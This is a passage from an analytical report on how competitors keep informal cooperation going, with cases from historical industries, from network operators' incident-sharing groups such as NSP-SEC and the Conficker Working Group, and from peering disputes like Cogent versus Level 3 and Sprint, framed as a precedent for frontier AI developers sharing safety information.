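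The American cotton industry fits this well. William Gilmour built a successful power loom in 1817, did not patent it, and let another mechanic have the drawings for $10. Many later improvements spread the same way, and by 1835 weaving a yard of coarse cloth took about 8 minutes, down from about 40 by hand. Exclusive rights to a loom design were worth little compared with using it. One manufacturer earned a single payment of $15 for licensing a patented loom, but more than $200 a year from each loom it ran itself. By 1833 power looms had replaced hand looms for coarse cloth. Extensive sharing then seems to have stopped, and inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

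Their steel case fits the theory less neatly. American producers of Bessemer steel shared knowledge from 1867 to 1877. When they stopped, steel rails had only 57% of the market and iron rails had the rest. Under the simple version of the theory, they should have kept sharing for several more years.

### Enforcement without a court

A steel engineer who took help without giving any would not face a lawsuit. But Schrader reports that news of uncooperative behaviour spread quickly in the industry, so cheating one partner put several relationships at risk.

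To apply the second formula, suppose A has five partners and cheats one of them, who notices with probability 0.2. If all five then stop cooperating, A's loss is five times as large as it would be if only that partner stopped, and the threshold for *d* falls from 0.83 back to 0.5. A could do better by cheating all five at once, but the chance that at least one notices would then be about 67%, and the threshold about 0.6. Gossip can therefore make up for much of the effect of poor detection, if people believe it and act on it.

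The legal scholar Robert Ellickson described this sort of enforcement in *Order Without Law* (1991), a study of cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California. The law on who pays when cattle stray differs between parts of the county, but the ranchers mostly ignore it and expect owners to take responsibility for their animals. Neighbours keep a rough mental tally of favours and damage. When somebody falls too far behind, the others complain, then spread the word, and may eventually threaten to harm the animals. They seldom go to court. Ellickson thought such norms arise in close-knit groups, where members have some power over one another and news circulates easily.

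In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes similar features in groups that had managed shared pastures and irrigation systems for generations. These groups knew who was entitled to use the resource, kept watch on one another, and punished first offences lightly. People make mistakes, and when punishment is light, one wrong accusation does not end the arrangement.

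Companies sometimes supervise informal trading themselves. In *"Managed" informal information trading*, von Hippel and Schrader (1996) write that many managers are reluctant to let employees trade information without oversight or records, for fear of losing more than they gain. To address this, oil companies used scouts, employees who traded exploration news with their counterparts under management's supervision.

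### The five conditions

Five conditions for keeping an informal bargain follow from the formulas and these cases.

*Mutual gain* means that each party expects to do better if both keep the bargain than if neither does, even after accounting for any help this gives its rival. In the formulas, *R* must be greater than *P* for both sides. Aerospace companies don't meet this condition in the weeks before a big contract is awarded, when sharing a technique could make them lose it.

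*Detection of breaches* means that an injured party can find out who broke the bargain often enough to deter cheating. Steel companies could only partly do this. Their norm was to refer people to the source rather than pass on another company's information. But if a mill's technique turned up at a neighbouring plant, the mill could not easily tell whether a trading partner had leaked it or an equipment supplier had noticed it on a visit. Some managers admitted they could not control where their information went.

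A *continuing relationship* requires both parties to expect to keep dealing with each other, with no definite end, and to care enough about the future for *d* to reach the threshold. A network whose new owner will shut it down next month doesn't meet this condition, since it can stop upgrading its links now without facing retaliation. Groups formed around a new technology may stop meeting it more gradually. Darcy Allen (not the economist who studied Cleveland) and Potts (2016) describe early enthusiasts pooling what they know about a technology's uses, costs and problems. Most such pools are temporary because the information soon loses its value.

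A *usable sanction* is a loss that the injured party can impose without a court and without too much harm to itself, and that outweighs what the other side gained by cheating. Refusing to trade with Quanex was not a sanction, because Quanex did not want to trade. Ending a peering connection is a weak sanction for a small network whose customers need to reach a broadband company with millions of homes, because the small network would suffer more than the company.

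*Trusted membership* means that the parties know who belongs to the group, have reason to think that members can return favours and will keep to the terms, and can exclude outsiders. Some operators think that networks missing from the PeeringDB directory do not meet this condition.

The conditions overlap. A company that gains nothing from cooperation loses nothing by being excluded, so Quanex fails both the mutual gain condition and the sanction condition. How good detection has to be also depends on how severe the sanction is.

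### Whether the list only fits the successes

Features that successful cases of cooperation have in common don't necessarily explain why they succeeded. The steel companies, for example, also had electric furnaces and trade associations. Von Hippel's main sample has this weakness because all ten companies traded know-how, leaving none to compare them with. Bessen and Nuvolari likewise chose their three cases because people had shared knowledge in them. The surveys of peering agreements have the same weakness.

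Mutual gain is the explanation least weakened by the objection. Schrader deliberately collected cases in which managers refused to share information, and found that they refused when sharing would hurt their company more or bring it less in return. The aerospace engineers and the cotton mill industry also each shared in one period and not in another.

The evidence that cooperation also needs detection, a continuing relationship and a usable sanction is thinner. It comes mainly from the formulas, which are logically sound but describe a much simpler world than the steel industry. Schrader's remark that news travelled fast comes from interviews, and nobody compared industries where it did with industries where it did not. Schrader also found that how long two people had known each other had little effect on whether one helped the other. This may not count against the need for a continuing relationship,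 because people who met only last year may expect to deal with each other for decades.

Trusted membership probably matters most when outsiders could do damage with what they receive. Some rivals seem to cooperate without it. If the Cleveland ironmakers really did publish valuable designs for anyone to read, they cooperated without controlling who benefited. Route servers are a milder example, because they connect networks to unvetted peers. An outsider who uses a furnace design costs its owner some profit, and an unknown peer can do only limited harm before the other side disconnects it. An account of an unrepaired security flaw is more dangerous, because a single untrustworthy recipient can use it to attack everyone else.

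## How engineers at rival networks share outage and attack information

Engineers at competing networks warn one another about outages and attacks. These warnings are a closer precedent for sharing AI safety information than peering is, because they contain sensitive information, some of which an attacker could use. The engineers discuss general problems in groups that anyone can join, and share more dangerous information only in groups with strict entry rules.

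The best-known open groups are NANOG in North America and RIPE, which covers Europe and the Middle East. Both hold regular meetings and run mailing lists with public archives. An engineer who sees something strange can ask thousands of colleagues at once whether they see it too, but anyone can answer and read the replies.

### How operators repaired the YouTube misrouting

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom blocked YouTube on government orders. It set up a route that discarded traffic to YouTube, which should have affected only its own customers, but it also announced the route to other networks. Renesys (2008), a company that monitored internet routing, estimated that the false route reached just over two-thirds of the internet.

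YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them, including the three that the YouTube website used. PCCW, Pakistan Telecom's transit provider, received the announcement at 18:47 UTC and passed it on without checking whose addresses they were. Routers follow the most specific route they have, so those that received the announcement sent traffic for the 256 addresses to Pakistan. Within three minutes, 97 of the networks Renesys could observe had adopted the route.

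YouTube first visibly responded 80 minutes later, at 20:07, by announcing the same 256 addresses itself. Routers then had two equally specific routes, and about 40 networks switched back within two minutes. At 20:18 YouTube split the block into two more specific halves of 128 addresses, and another 25 networks switched back. However, RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* (2008), a case study by the European address registry, found that the halves reached only 21 of the networks that feed its monitoring system, compared with 112 for YouTube's original block. Many operators ignore announcements for blocks that small.

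YouTube could not complete the repair alone, and the emergency ended only when PCCW withdrew the false route at about 21:00. Renesys wrote that PCCW had disconnected Pakistan Telecom, but according to RIPE NCC, PCCW dropped only the routes that Pakistan Telecom had originated and kept carrying those of other Pakistani networks.

Renesys credits the recovery to quick work by YouTube's staff and cooperation from other providers, but does not say who contacted whom. The first alarm probably did not come from the open NANOG mailing list. What seems to be the list's first message about the hijack was sent at 20:27, twenty minutes after YouTube had begun to respond. Its sender, quoted in a reply by Pina (2008), *YouTube IP Hijacking*, asked whether other operators would block all of Pakistan Telecom's announcements or only the false one.

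In *When internet interconnection trouble occurs, immediate coordination kicks in*, Uta Meier-Hahn argues that network engineers coordinate immediately and worldwide through the routing system, while bodies such as the registries have no say in how engineers run their networks. YouTube's countermeasures fit this description because they were route announcements, and other networks' routers responded to them within minutes.

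The mailing list was more useful after the hijacking. The next day Matsuzaki (2008), an engineer at the Japanese provider IIJ, reported in *YouTube IP Hijacking* having shown the NANOG thread to a PCCW employee at a conference in Taipei and suggested that PCCW start checking its customers' announcements. Four days after the hijacking, Karrenberg (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack*, sent RIPE NCC's analysis to RIPE's routing list.

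Operators are supposed to filter what their customers announce, and PCCW broke this informal norm by not filtering Pakistan Telecom. Renesys thought filtering would have been practical, because Pakistan Telecom carried fewer than a thousand address blocks. But *YouTube IP Hijacking* (Pilosov, 2008), a summary of the NANOG thread, reported claims that nobody filtered customers above a certain size. Everyone could see PCCW's breach, but operators who neglected the same check were in a poor position to punish it. Pilosov also asked people to stop posting about how bad PCCW was, and complained that the thread had run to over a hundred messages, many from people who did not understand how operators work.

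### Vetted groups

A list that anybody can read is a poor place to discuss an attack in progress. *Secrecy versus Openness* (Schmidt, 2014), a doctoral thesis on internet security communities, quotes a researcher who said that if he posted evidence about a botnet, a set of hijacked computers controlled as a group, its owners would read the message, move the botnet and change the password.

Engineers at rival networks set up closed mailing lists to share information about attacks. One of the most influential was NSP-SEC, which began in the early 2000s and served security engineers at internet providers. Under its published rules, applicants had to work in operational security for a network or content provider and have the authority to log into a router and stop an attack, or to call someone who would. The group excluded journalists and told people who only wanted to learn to go elsewhere.

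Each applicant needed two members to vouch for them, at least one from another organisation. The moderators sent the applicant's details to the whole list, gave members 48 hours to object, and then decided. ASN-SEC, a similar list, requires both people vouching to come from outside the applicant's organisation.

Members could not forward a message without the sender's permission, even to a colleague at their own company, and could not use the information for commercial gain. If somebody complained about a member, the moderators sent that member the complaint without the complainant's name and allowed 72 hours for a reply. A majority of moderators could then expel the member.

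The moderators also selected existing members for periodic re-vetting. Two other members had to approve them again, and members under review in the same round could not approve one another. In the list discussion *membership criteria*, one member said that even a security chief who moved from Akamai to Google should leave and reapply, but added that this was a personal reading of the rules.

Ops-Trust, another vetted group, built its own web portal for handling nominations, and this developed into software called Trident that other groups can use. As Trident's *Trust Group Member Activities* explains, anyone who vouches for a candidate must confirm three statements:

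- They have met the candidate in person more than once.
- They trust the candidate to take action.
- They will "share membership fate" with the candidate.

If the group expels a new member for a breach of trust, it may also expel whoever vouched for them. Schmidt found that other security communities held vouchers responsible in the same way. The rule gives members a strong reason to vouch carefully, and it partly makes up for the difficulty of detecting leaks, since the voucher usually knows the candidate better than anyone else. But it also gives a voucher who discovers a leak a reason to keep quiet.

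Members of these groups often mark information using the Traffic Light Protocol, currently a set of five labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
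| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels show how the sender wants the information handled, but a dishonest recipient can ignore them. Trident points out that the recipient is responsible for handling the information properly. For especially sensitive work, such as a criminal investigation, the manual recommends setting up a new group that includes only the victims.

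Some information leaked anyway. In March 2010 someone asked on NANOG why a supposedly secret NSP-SEC message was on the open internet. Kristoff (2010) replied in *NSP-SEC* that there had been a small number of leaks and that the group was far from perfect. Members would not know about every leak, so the true number was probably higher. The group still lasted for more than two decades, so the leaks evidently did not stop engineers from sharing.

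### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The millions of infected machines formed a botnet, and security experts feared that the worm's unknown author would use it to attack important parts of the internet.

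Every day, each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could predict the names and needed to register only one to take command. Competing antivirus companies, Microsoft, academic researchers and domain registries formed an informal group to stop this. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how they also predicted the names and tried to register or block every one first.

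In February 2009 the author released a new version, and nearly a million infected computers updated to it despite the group's efforts. From 1 April the new version generated 50,000 names a day, 200 times as many as before, under the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries to block them. It largely succeeded, mainly because the national registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, cooperated.

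Members saw keeping the botnet out of its author's control as their biggest success and not getting the infected machines cleaned as their biggest failure. Millions of computers still carried the earlier versions of the worm when the report was written. Some members thought they should have worked with internet providers on the clean-up from the start, while others doubted that a complete clean-up was realistic. Blocking the domain names probably went better because it required only a small job from each of about a hundred registries, whereas cleaning the computers depended on millions of owners who had never heard of the group.

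The Rendon Group got its evidence mostly from the participants. It interviewed 15 members, and the core members reviewed the draft and helped write the recommendations. Nobody knows what the worm's author intended, so it is hard to say how much damage the members prevented.

Schmidt's account includes more of the group's internal conflicts. One founding member, who spent almost $100,000 on domain names before ICANN and the registries joined in, gave infection data to a contact at the Chinese domain registry so the registry could find and clean infected machines. Other members objected that the group should have decided this together, and some accused him of selling the data. He denied selling it but did not deny sharing it. The group did not expel him, but after a reorganisation he was no longer on the core mailing list.

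On another occasion, independent researchers were about to publish technical details of the worm, and members feared this would help its author. According to one of Schmidt's anonymous interviewees, influential members considered asking the police to seize the researchers' computers. No outside body had appointed these members or could overrule them, and the researchers had never agreed to their rules.

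In response to some of these problems, the Rendon Group recommends agreeing early on how members may use shared data, monitoring whether they comply, and storing the data with a neutral party. It also suggests hiring two or three people to manage the volunteers' work. Its advice on decision-making is less clear, since it recommends both a leadership team with formal procedures and a consensus model without hierarchy.

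Cooperation with the US government went badly. Route Fifty (2011) quoted one interviewee who described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", and officials received information but shared little in return. Researchers also sometimes withheld sensitive details from police because, as one of Schmidt's interviewees explained, police might have to disclose the researchers' messages to the defendant in a criminal trial. This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's argument that people share less when sharing has legal consequences, although a duty to disclose evidence to a defendant is different from a duty to report an incident.

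### Trust between people

Schmidt concludes that a vetted group like NSP-SEC works only while its members are more loyal to it than to their companies. Members trusted one another more than they trusted their co-workers. One member told Schmidt that people had to be sure the others would not pass information to their own employers. They also had to be able to ask a competitor to cut off a source of attacks and know that the competitor would do it without asking for more evidence or arguing.

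Companies tolerate this because most members work for businesses that suffer from attacks or sell protection against them, and a well-connected engineer can get help within minutes. Senki's *How do you get 29 organizations to collaborate*, a guide for security teams, tells employers to pay for travel to the groups' meetings because trust depends on people meeting in person. According to Schmidt, employers put the arrangement at risk when they pressure members to hand over the group's data. A frontier AI developer might find this divided loyalty harder to accept, since a safety finding can reveal much more about a company's product than a list of attacking computers does.

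Schmidt's conclusions are based on 27 formal interviews, mostly from 2011 and 2012, about the Conficker response and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Schmidt found the interviewees through press reports and referrals from other interviewees, so the sample leans towards respected insiders. People the groups had rejected might have given a less favourable account.

Other researchers also found that trust was personal. Mathew and Cheshire (2017) argued in *Risky Business* that protection against address hijacking, spam and forged answers from the domain name system depends on trust between people as well as on technology. Their later work, summarised in *Trust, Cooperation, and Learning in Information Security*, combined a survey with ethnography (close observation of people at work). It found that the more sensitive the information was, the more likely people were to share it only within small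 circles whose members knew one another. Formal institutions could help such relationships form but could not replace them. *Scalable and Accepted Methods for Trust Building in Operational Communities*, an informal study of four such groups by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also treats trust as what determines whether a community succeeds or fails.

A shared professional identity also seems to help. In *Creating connectivity*, Meier-Hahn (2015) studied how engineers cooperate when their employers compete. A later APNIC article on the same subject, *The Internet was built on trust — but what does it run on?* (2017), describes engineers who see themselves as a community with a technical legacy from the years when building the internet required cooperation. They regard a connection between two networks as almost a personal relationship.

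Relying on personal trust makes these groups hard to enter. Mathew and Cheshire found that people learn more advanced security skills inside the trusted circles, so outsiders struggle to get the experience they need for admission. One of Schmidt's interviewees managed it as a graduate student. He was shut out of a chat channel after asking for a criminal program's source code, so he set up a decoy computer, captured malicious software himself and offered the group what he found. A senior researcher later worked with him for several months and introduced him to others. Few newcomers have the time or skill for this. Only about 5% of the technical experts Schmidt interviewed were women, which suggests that admitting people through acquaintances had not made the membership very diverse.

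Personal trust also weakens as a group grows. Trident's manual mentions an estimate from a 2015 workshop that trust begins to decline noticeably at around 100 people, though the original Ops-Trust group was many times larger. When the Conficker group passed a hundred members, some began to suspect that the worm's author might have joined. The group then split into subgroups, which made leaks less dangerous but left only the core members with a full picture. One interviewee thought the core used secrecy to "solidify positions". Frontier AI developers are few enough that a group with several people from each would stay well below 100.

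NSP-SEC closed because it lacked people to run it. Fraizer (2025) quotes the closing notice of 10 January 2025, in which the veteran member Barry Greene wrote that many members were retiring and the rest were too busy to administer the group. Greene (2025), in *New c-nsp, j-nsp, a-nsp, etc mailing lists*, added that most of the old members had moved to more effective groups, and advised newcomers to try a FIRST working group or NANOG's security sessions. One reader followed the link to the FIRST group but could not find a mailing list there. The cooperation seems to have outlived NSP-SEC mainly because the members already knew one another and could continue elsewhere.

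### Writing the norms down

In 2014 a group of operators turned some of these expectations into a public list called Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). Networks that join must filter false announcements from their customers, keep their contact details up to date, and publish which addresses they intend to announce. MANRS also encourages them to block packets with forged source addresses. If PCCW had followed the filtering rule in 2008, YouTube's traffic would not have gone to Pakistan.

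Membership is voluntary, but it is easier to check whether networks follow a published list than an unwritten norm, because much of what a network announces is publicly visible. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) used public routing data to compare members with other networks. Members were more likely to follow the recommended practices, but some did not meet all of MANRS's requirements. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to MANRS, because careful operators are probably more likely to join.

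Operators can sometimes change decades-old habits. *Peer(ing) pressure* (2025) describes a campaign that made real progress on a cybercrime problem that had troubled network engineers for over thirty years, in a competitive market where incentives often discourage shared fixes. In May 2026, after a survey of its community, MANRS (2026) announced a working group, open to anyone interested, to review its rules for network operators.

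## Peering disputes and what caused them

Depeering, in which one network ends its peering connection with another, is the main sanction available to operators that have no contract to enforce. An operator that thinks a peer is taking advantage of it can disconnect, or threaten to, until the peer pays or changes its behaviour. But depeering also breaks the cooperation it is supposed to protect, and much of the harm falls on customers who had no part in the dispute.

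### Customers with one provider

If the two Nairobi providers, A and B, disconnect, local email between their customers goes back to travelling through Europe. The email still arrives, but more slowly, and both companies pay more for transit.

The largest carriers buy no transit, so they cannot fall back on it when a peering link is cut. *Internet Captivity and the De-peering Menace* (Brown, Hepner and Popescu, 2009) lists 13 of these networks. Each reaches the whole internet only by peering with all the others. If two of them, say Sprint and Cogent, disconnect, a third carrier that peers with both will not carry traffic between them, because peers exchange traffic only for their own customers.

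If Sprint and Cogent disconnect from each other, a company that buys only from Sprint cannot reach one that buys only from Cogent. Brown and colleagues call these customers captive. A company that buys from several providers can send its traffic another way, but having two providers doesn't always help. The supermarket chain Winn-Dixie bought connections from both AT&T and BellSouth, but BellSouth's own route to the internet ran through AT&T, so Winn-Dixie depended on AT&T either way.

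### Traffic ratios

A traffic ratio compares what a network sends over a peering link with what it receives. If A sends B 20 gigabits per second and gets 10 back, the ratio is 2:1.

Ratios matter because networks usually hand traffic over at the nearest place where they connect. Suppose A's customer in New York sends a file to B's customer in Los Angeles. A passes the file to B in New York, and B carries it across the country. When the Los Angeles customer sends a file back, B passes it to A in Los Angeles, and A carries it across the country. With balanced traffic, the two networks bear similar costs. If A sends B twice as much traffic as it receives, B carries about twice as much over long distances as A does.

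Sprint told its customers in 2008 that free peering is fair only if the two sides exchange roughly equal volumes of traffic. An engineer on NZNOG (2008), the New Zealand operators' mailing list, called this "intuitively credible nonsense". The engineer argued that customers had sent or requested every byte, so Sprint should charge its own customers for the cost of serving them. A network that hosts websites will always send more than it receives, because a request for a video is much smaller than the video itself.

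The ratio is also a poor measure of cost. If A carried the file to Los Angeles itself before handing it to B, B's cost would fall sharply while the ratio stayed at 2:1. Ratios probably became the standard complaint because both sides can measure them at the link, and because objecting to too much traffic sounds better than asking for payment.

### Level 3 and Cogent, 2005

On 5 October 2005 (6 October by its own account), Level 3, one of the largest carriers, stopped exchanging traffic with Cogent, which sold unusually cheap transit. In a statement that Light Reading published as *The carrier explains its decision to drop its peering relationship with Cogent* (2005), Level 3 said that Cogent sent it far more traffic than it sent back, so Level 3 was subsidising a competitor. Level 3 had given written notice on 18 July, earlier than the 60 days the contract required, and Cogent had refused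 to discuss paying.

In a notice to customers, which an operator forwarded to NANOG (2005), Cogent complained that Level 3 had ended the agreement without cause while Cogent was complying with it, but conceded that the contract allowed this. The two accounts are compatible, because Level 3 no longer liked an agreement that Cogent had not broken.

Either company could have ended the split, Level 3 by reconnecting or Cogent by buying transit from another network. One operator on NANOG said the question was which side would "blink first", and added that Cogent had won a similar standoff with Teleglobe and lost one with OpenTransit. Cogent increased the pressure on Level 3 by offering a year of free transit to any customer who depended on Level 3 alone.

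Level 3 reconnected on 7 October, at first only until 9 November. By then, according to BetaNews' *Level 3, Cogent Agree on Traffic Deal* (2005), Congress had threatened to get involved. On 28 October the companies agreed to keep peering for free. Light Reading's *Level 3, Cogent Kiss & Peer Up* (2005) reports that the new agreement limited the traffic exchanged, penalised a company that failed to correct an imbalance, and committed the companies to warning customers before any future disconnection. Level 3's chief executive apologised to both companies' customers.

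Mutual gain was the first of the five conditions to fail, at least in Level 3's estimate. The sanction was then less usable than Level 3 had expected. Brown and colleagues counted about 5,100 address blocks that depended on Level 3 alone, compared with about 2,300 for Cogent. Level 3 therefore had more than twice as many blocks whose customers had reason to complain, and Cogent was offering those customers free service.

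### Sprint and Cogent, 2008

Sprint and Cogent began a trial of free peering in 2006. According to a press report quoted on NANOG, Sprint said that Cogent had failed to exchange the agreed minimum traffic and then ignored repeated bills for the connection. Sprint sued Cogent. Sprint's requirements for free peering were demanding, and one operator writing on NANOG (2008) ranked it first among networks that were hard to get free peering from.

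Sprint and Cogent had ten connections. Sprint began closing them on 7 October 2008, one or two ports a week, and shut the last two on 30 October. *Sprint and Cogent reconnect, but for how long?* (2008), a blog post written just after the dispute, interprets this slow schedule as an attempt to make Cogent give in. Cogent instead offered every Sprint customer who lost access a free 100-megabit connection for as long as the split lasted.

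Neither Sprint nor Cogent bought transit, as Gilmore pointed out in *Sprint v. Cogent, some clarity & facts* (2008) during a long and often misinformed argument on the operators' list. Before the split, Renesys saw 10,904 address blocks reachable over the link, of which only 1,952 had another path. The other 8,952, or 82%, were captive to one side or the other and made up 3.3% of all blocks in the global routing table.

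Sprint's captive customers included parts of the US Department of Justice, the drug company Pfizer and 65 educational institutions. Cogent's included parts of NASA, the New York court system and 63 educational institutions. For three days, Sprint's captive addresses could not exchange traffic with Cogent's.

Sprint reconnected on 2 November and called the reconnection temporary. On 22 December the companies announced a confidential multi-year agreement. They said it followed both sides' existing policies, which leaves open whether Cogent paid.

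Opinions differed on who had behaved worse. A contributor to NANOG's *Why do some companies get depeered and some don't?* accused Cogent of using the trial to get connected and then altering its route announcements so that any disconnection would cut customers off. If that is true, Cogent deliberately made disconnection too painful for Sprint to use as a sanction. The accusation came from one angry participant, but networks do have an incentive to do this, because a network without a backup route is harder to depeer.

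Cogent was also in a third such split, with the Swedish carrier Telia in March 2008. The measurements below come from Brown and colleagues.

| Cogent's opponent | Dates of the split | Share of the world's address blocks affected | Captive blocks: opponent / Cogent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 5–7 October 2005 | 4.3% | about 5,100 / about 2,300 |
| Telia | 13–28 March 2008 | 1.6% | not given |
| Sprint | 30 October–2 November 2008 | 3.3% | 6,603 / 2,349 |

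After Telia and Cogent reconnected, Telia sent traffic for almost 3,000 more blocks through Cogent, and Cogent sent traffic for 600 fewer through Telia. If Cogent had been sending too much traffic, both changes would have made the exchange more balanced, so Renesys suspected that this dispute was also about ratios.

### Cogent and Hurricane Electric, since 2009

Some disputes remain unresolved. Cogent and Hurricane Electric, another large carrier, do not exchange traffic over the newer IPv6 addresses. *Peering Disputes Migrate to IPv6* (Miller, 2009) reports that Hurricane Electric baked a cake with a message asking Cogent to peer and brought it to a NANOG meeting in October 2009. Cogent still did not peer with Hurricane Electric over IPv6.

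Hurricane Electric's side of the dispute is much better documented than Cogent's. In a post to NANOG, Hurricane Electric said that Cogent did not want to help it in any way. It acknowledged that network operators normally don't discuss peering in public, but did so at length because it believed nothing else had got through to Cogent.

In January 2026 engineers on NANOG were still discussing the split. One often had to add another provider just to reach Cogent's IPv6 customers, but called it "almost a non-issue" because so little traffic went there.

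The dispute has lasted because it does little harm. Strong (2015), an engineer at Cloudflare, noted in *IPv6 Cogent vs Hurricane Electric* that few if any captive customers on either network lacked an IPv4 connection, and that the IPv4 internet was not split. Most programs also hide the failure by falling back on IPv4 when IPv6 doesn't work, as Murenin (2016) explains in *The IPv6 Travesty that is Cogent's refusal to peer Hurricane Electric*. When one of Facebook's addresses stopped working over IPv6 in 2013, nobody noticed for days.

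The Level 3 and Sprint disputes ended within weeks because customers were furious. In this dispute, neither company can put pressure on the other by refusing to connect, because the refusal does almost no harm. The two companies would also gain little from connecting, and Cogent may think a rival would get most of the benefit.

### Comcast, Level 3 and Netflix, 2010 to 2014

A network can also put pressure on a peer without disconnecting. It can decline to add capacity as their link fills up, so that video stalls every evening.

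In November 2010 Level 3 won a contract to deliver Netflix's films. Comcast, the largest American broadband company, then asked Level 3 for a recurring fee. Comcast said that Level 3 wanted to send it about five times as much traffic as Comcast sent back. Level 3 had made the same argument against Cogent in 2005. Level 3 replied that Comcast's customers had requested the films and had already paid Comcast to deliver them. Level 3 agreed to pay under protest, and the companies settled on undisclosed terms in 2013.

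Netflix later delivered more of its films through Cogent and other transit carriers, whose links to Comcast became congested. Netflix reported an average speed on Comcast of 1.51 megabits per second in January 2014. In February it agreed to pay Comcast for direct connections, and by March the average had risen to 2.5 megabits per second. The fast recovery suggests that the bottleneck was where the networks met, not in customers' homes.

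Measurement Lab, a research group that collects speed tests from volunteers, looked for the same effect at several other broadband companies. In 2014 it reported that customers' speeds fell on connections between certain broadband companies and transit carriers, often in several cities at once. In New York, customers of Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon had slow connections through Cogent, while Cablevision customers did not. Measurement Lab concluded that business relationships, not technical faults, were to blame. But congestion measurements show only where capacity was short, not whether Comcast should have added it for free or Netflix should have paid for it sooner.

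A consultant on NANOG was sure that Comcast had let the links fill up as a policy in order to sell paid connections. Some of the consultant's clients, who sold telephone service over the internet, had bought these connections to escape congestion at busy times. The consultant worked for Comcast's unhappy customers and gave no information about Comcast's internal decisions, but the account fits what happened with Netflix.

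Cooperation between Netflix and Comcast failed because they lacked a sanction that both sides could use. Netflix could not credibly threaten to disconnect from Comcast, because it would have lost millions of viewers. Those viewers might have complained, but many had no other fast provider to switch to.

### Deutsche Telekom's disputes with Meta and Cloudflare

Meta had been paying Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, for direct connections under contracts dating from 2010. Mobile Europe's *Deutsche Telekom wins Meta IP transit case* puts the price at about €5.8 million a year. Meta reportedly asked for a 40% discount and Deutsche Telekom offered 16%, which left them about €1.4 million a year apart. That amount was trivial for either company, so they were more likely fighting over the precedent, since each had hundreds of other networks to deal with.

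Meta cancelled the contract in 2020 but kept using the connections, saying it would now do so for free under the industry norm of settlement-free peering. Deutsche Telekom replied that it would carry the data only for payment, and kept sending monthly bills, which Meta did not pay.

In May 2024 the regional court in Cologne ordered Meta's subsidiary to pay Deutsche Telekom more than €20 million. According to the court's press release (Landgericht Köln, 2024), the judges found that Deutsche Telekom's letter was an offer and that Meta accepted it by continuing to send data when it could have cut the connection. They treated Meta's emails saying that the service would be free as only a bargaining position. The court also found that even free use of another network's private links rests on a contract, though possibly an unwritten one.

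In September Meta moved its traffic to a transit provider. Meta's *Why We're Having to End Our Direct Peering Relationship With Deutsche Telekom* (2024) calls free peering the accepted global standard and says Meta has such arrangements with thousands of telecom providers. Deutsche Telekom's *Meta is not above the law* accuses Meta of abusing its bargaining power and says the switch went smoothly. Streaming Media Blog's *What Many Are Getting Wrong in the Meta and Deutsche Telekom Peering* (2024) sensibly points out that Meta had no duty to buy direct access, nor Deutsche Telekom to give it away.

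The appeal court in Düsseldorf ruled for Deutsche Telekom again on 10 February 2026 and raised the sum to more than €30 million for March 2021 to August 2024. According to Reuters' *Meta unit loses appeal against Deutsche Telekom over network services* (2026), Meta's subsidiary could still complain to Germany's federal court.

Meta and Deutsche Telekom both gained from connecting, because Deutsche Telekom's customers wanted Facebook and WhatsApp. They disagreed about how to divide the gain, and for years each thought the other was breaking the terms. Both could see exactly how much data crossed the links, but this didn't help them settle the dispute. The condition that breaches be detectable assumes that the parties agree on what a breach is.

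The ruling may also lead networks in Germany to disconnect earlier in a dispute, because a network that leaves a connection running while it argues about the price now risks having to pay it.

Cloudflare had refused for years to pay Deutsche Telekom and asked for free peering instead. Hesse (2026) writes in *Peering* that the dispute sent some of Deutsche Telekom's customer traffic through London or New York, with longer delays and lost data, and that websites using Cloudflare could load slowly. In September 2026 the companies announced that they would connect directly and that a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary would sell Cloudflare's security services to businesses.

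The sales partnership seems to have replaced a network fee, although Ernicke notes in *Weniger Umwege im Netz* that the companies did not say the connection was free, say where it would be, or promise that all their traffic would use it. The arrangement neatly resolves a dispute over precedent, because outsiders cannot tell who paid whom.

Vodafone's German network may be the next to face a peering dispute. Antipov (2026) writes in a Russian news report, *Интернет решили продавать по частям. Теперь провайдерам придётся платить за каждый гигабайт*, that Vodafone is changing how it connects to other networks and forcing its partners to reconsider the cost. According to the headline, providers will now have to pay for every gigabyte.

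### Comparing the explanations

Complaining networks nearly always cite unequal gains. But the ratio of traffic sent to traffic received is a poor measure of gain, and the outcomes of disputes do not follow it closely. Cogent sent Level 3 much more traffic than it received and still kept its free peering, while Netflix paid Comcast. Level 3 changed sides between 2005 and 2010, which suggests that networks choose whichever theory of fairness suits their current traffic.

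*A changed business model* explains the timing better. Level 3 said its agreement with Cogent had been balanced when the companies signed it. Level 3's own traffic with Comcast changed when it started delivering Netflix's films. This explanation is compatible with unequal gains, since a change of business often makes an old bargain lopsided. It suggests that informal bargains are most at risk when one party starts doing something new.

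Market power over captive customers best explains who ends up paying. Van Schewick (2024) argues in *A Deutsche Telekom Shakedown* that Deutsche Telekom was trying to get paid twice for data its own customers had requested. Level 3 and Sprint gave way within days despite having far more captive address blocks than Cogent, but their captive customers were mostly organisations that could buy from Cogent the following week, and Cogent was offering to connect them for free. A household with only one fast broadband company in its street is much more captive than those organisations were.

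Both sides can also have power. The German courts held that Deutsche Telekom had not abused a dominant position, because its customers would have demanded Meta's services and Meta could reroute its traffic. Cloudflare could also route around Deutsche Telekom, but its users got worse service for years, so rerouting seems less attractive in practice than it does in the judgment.

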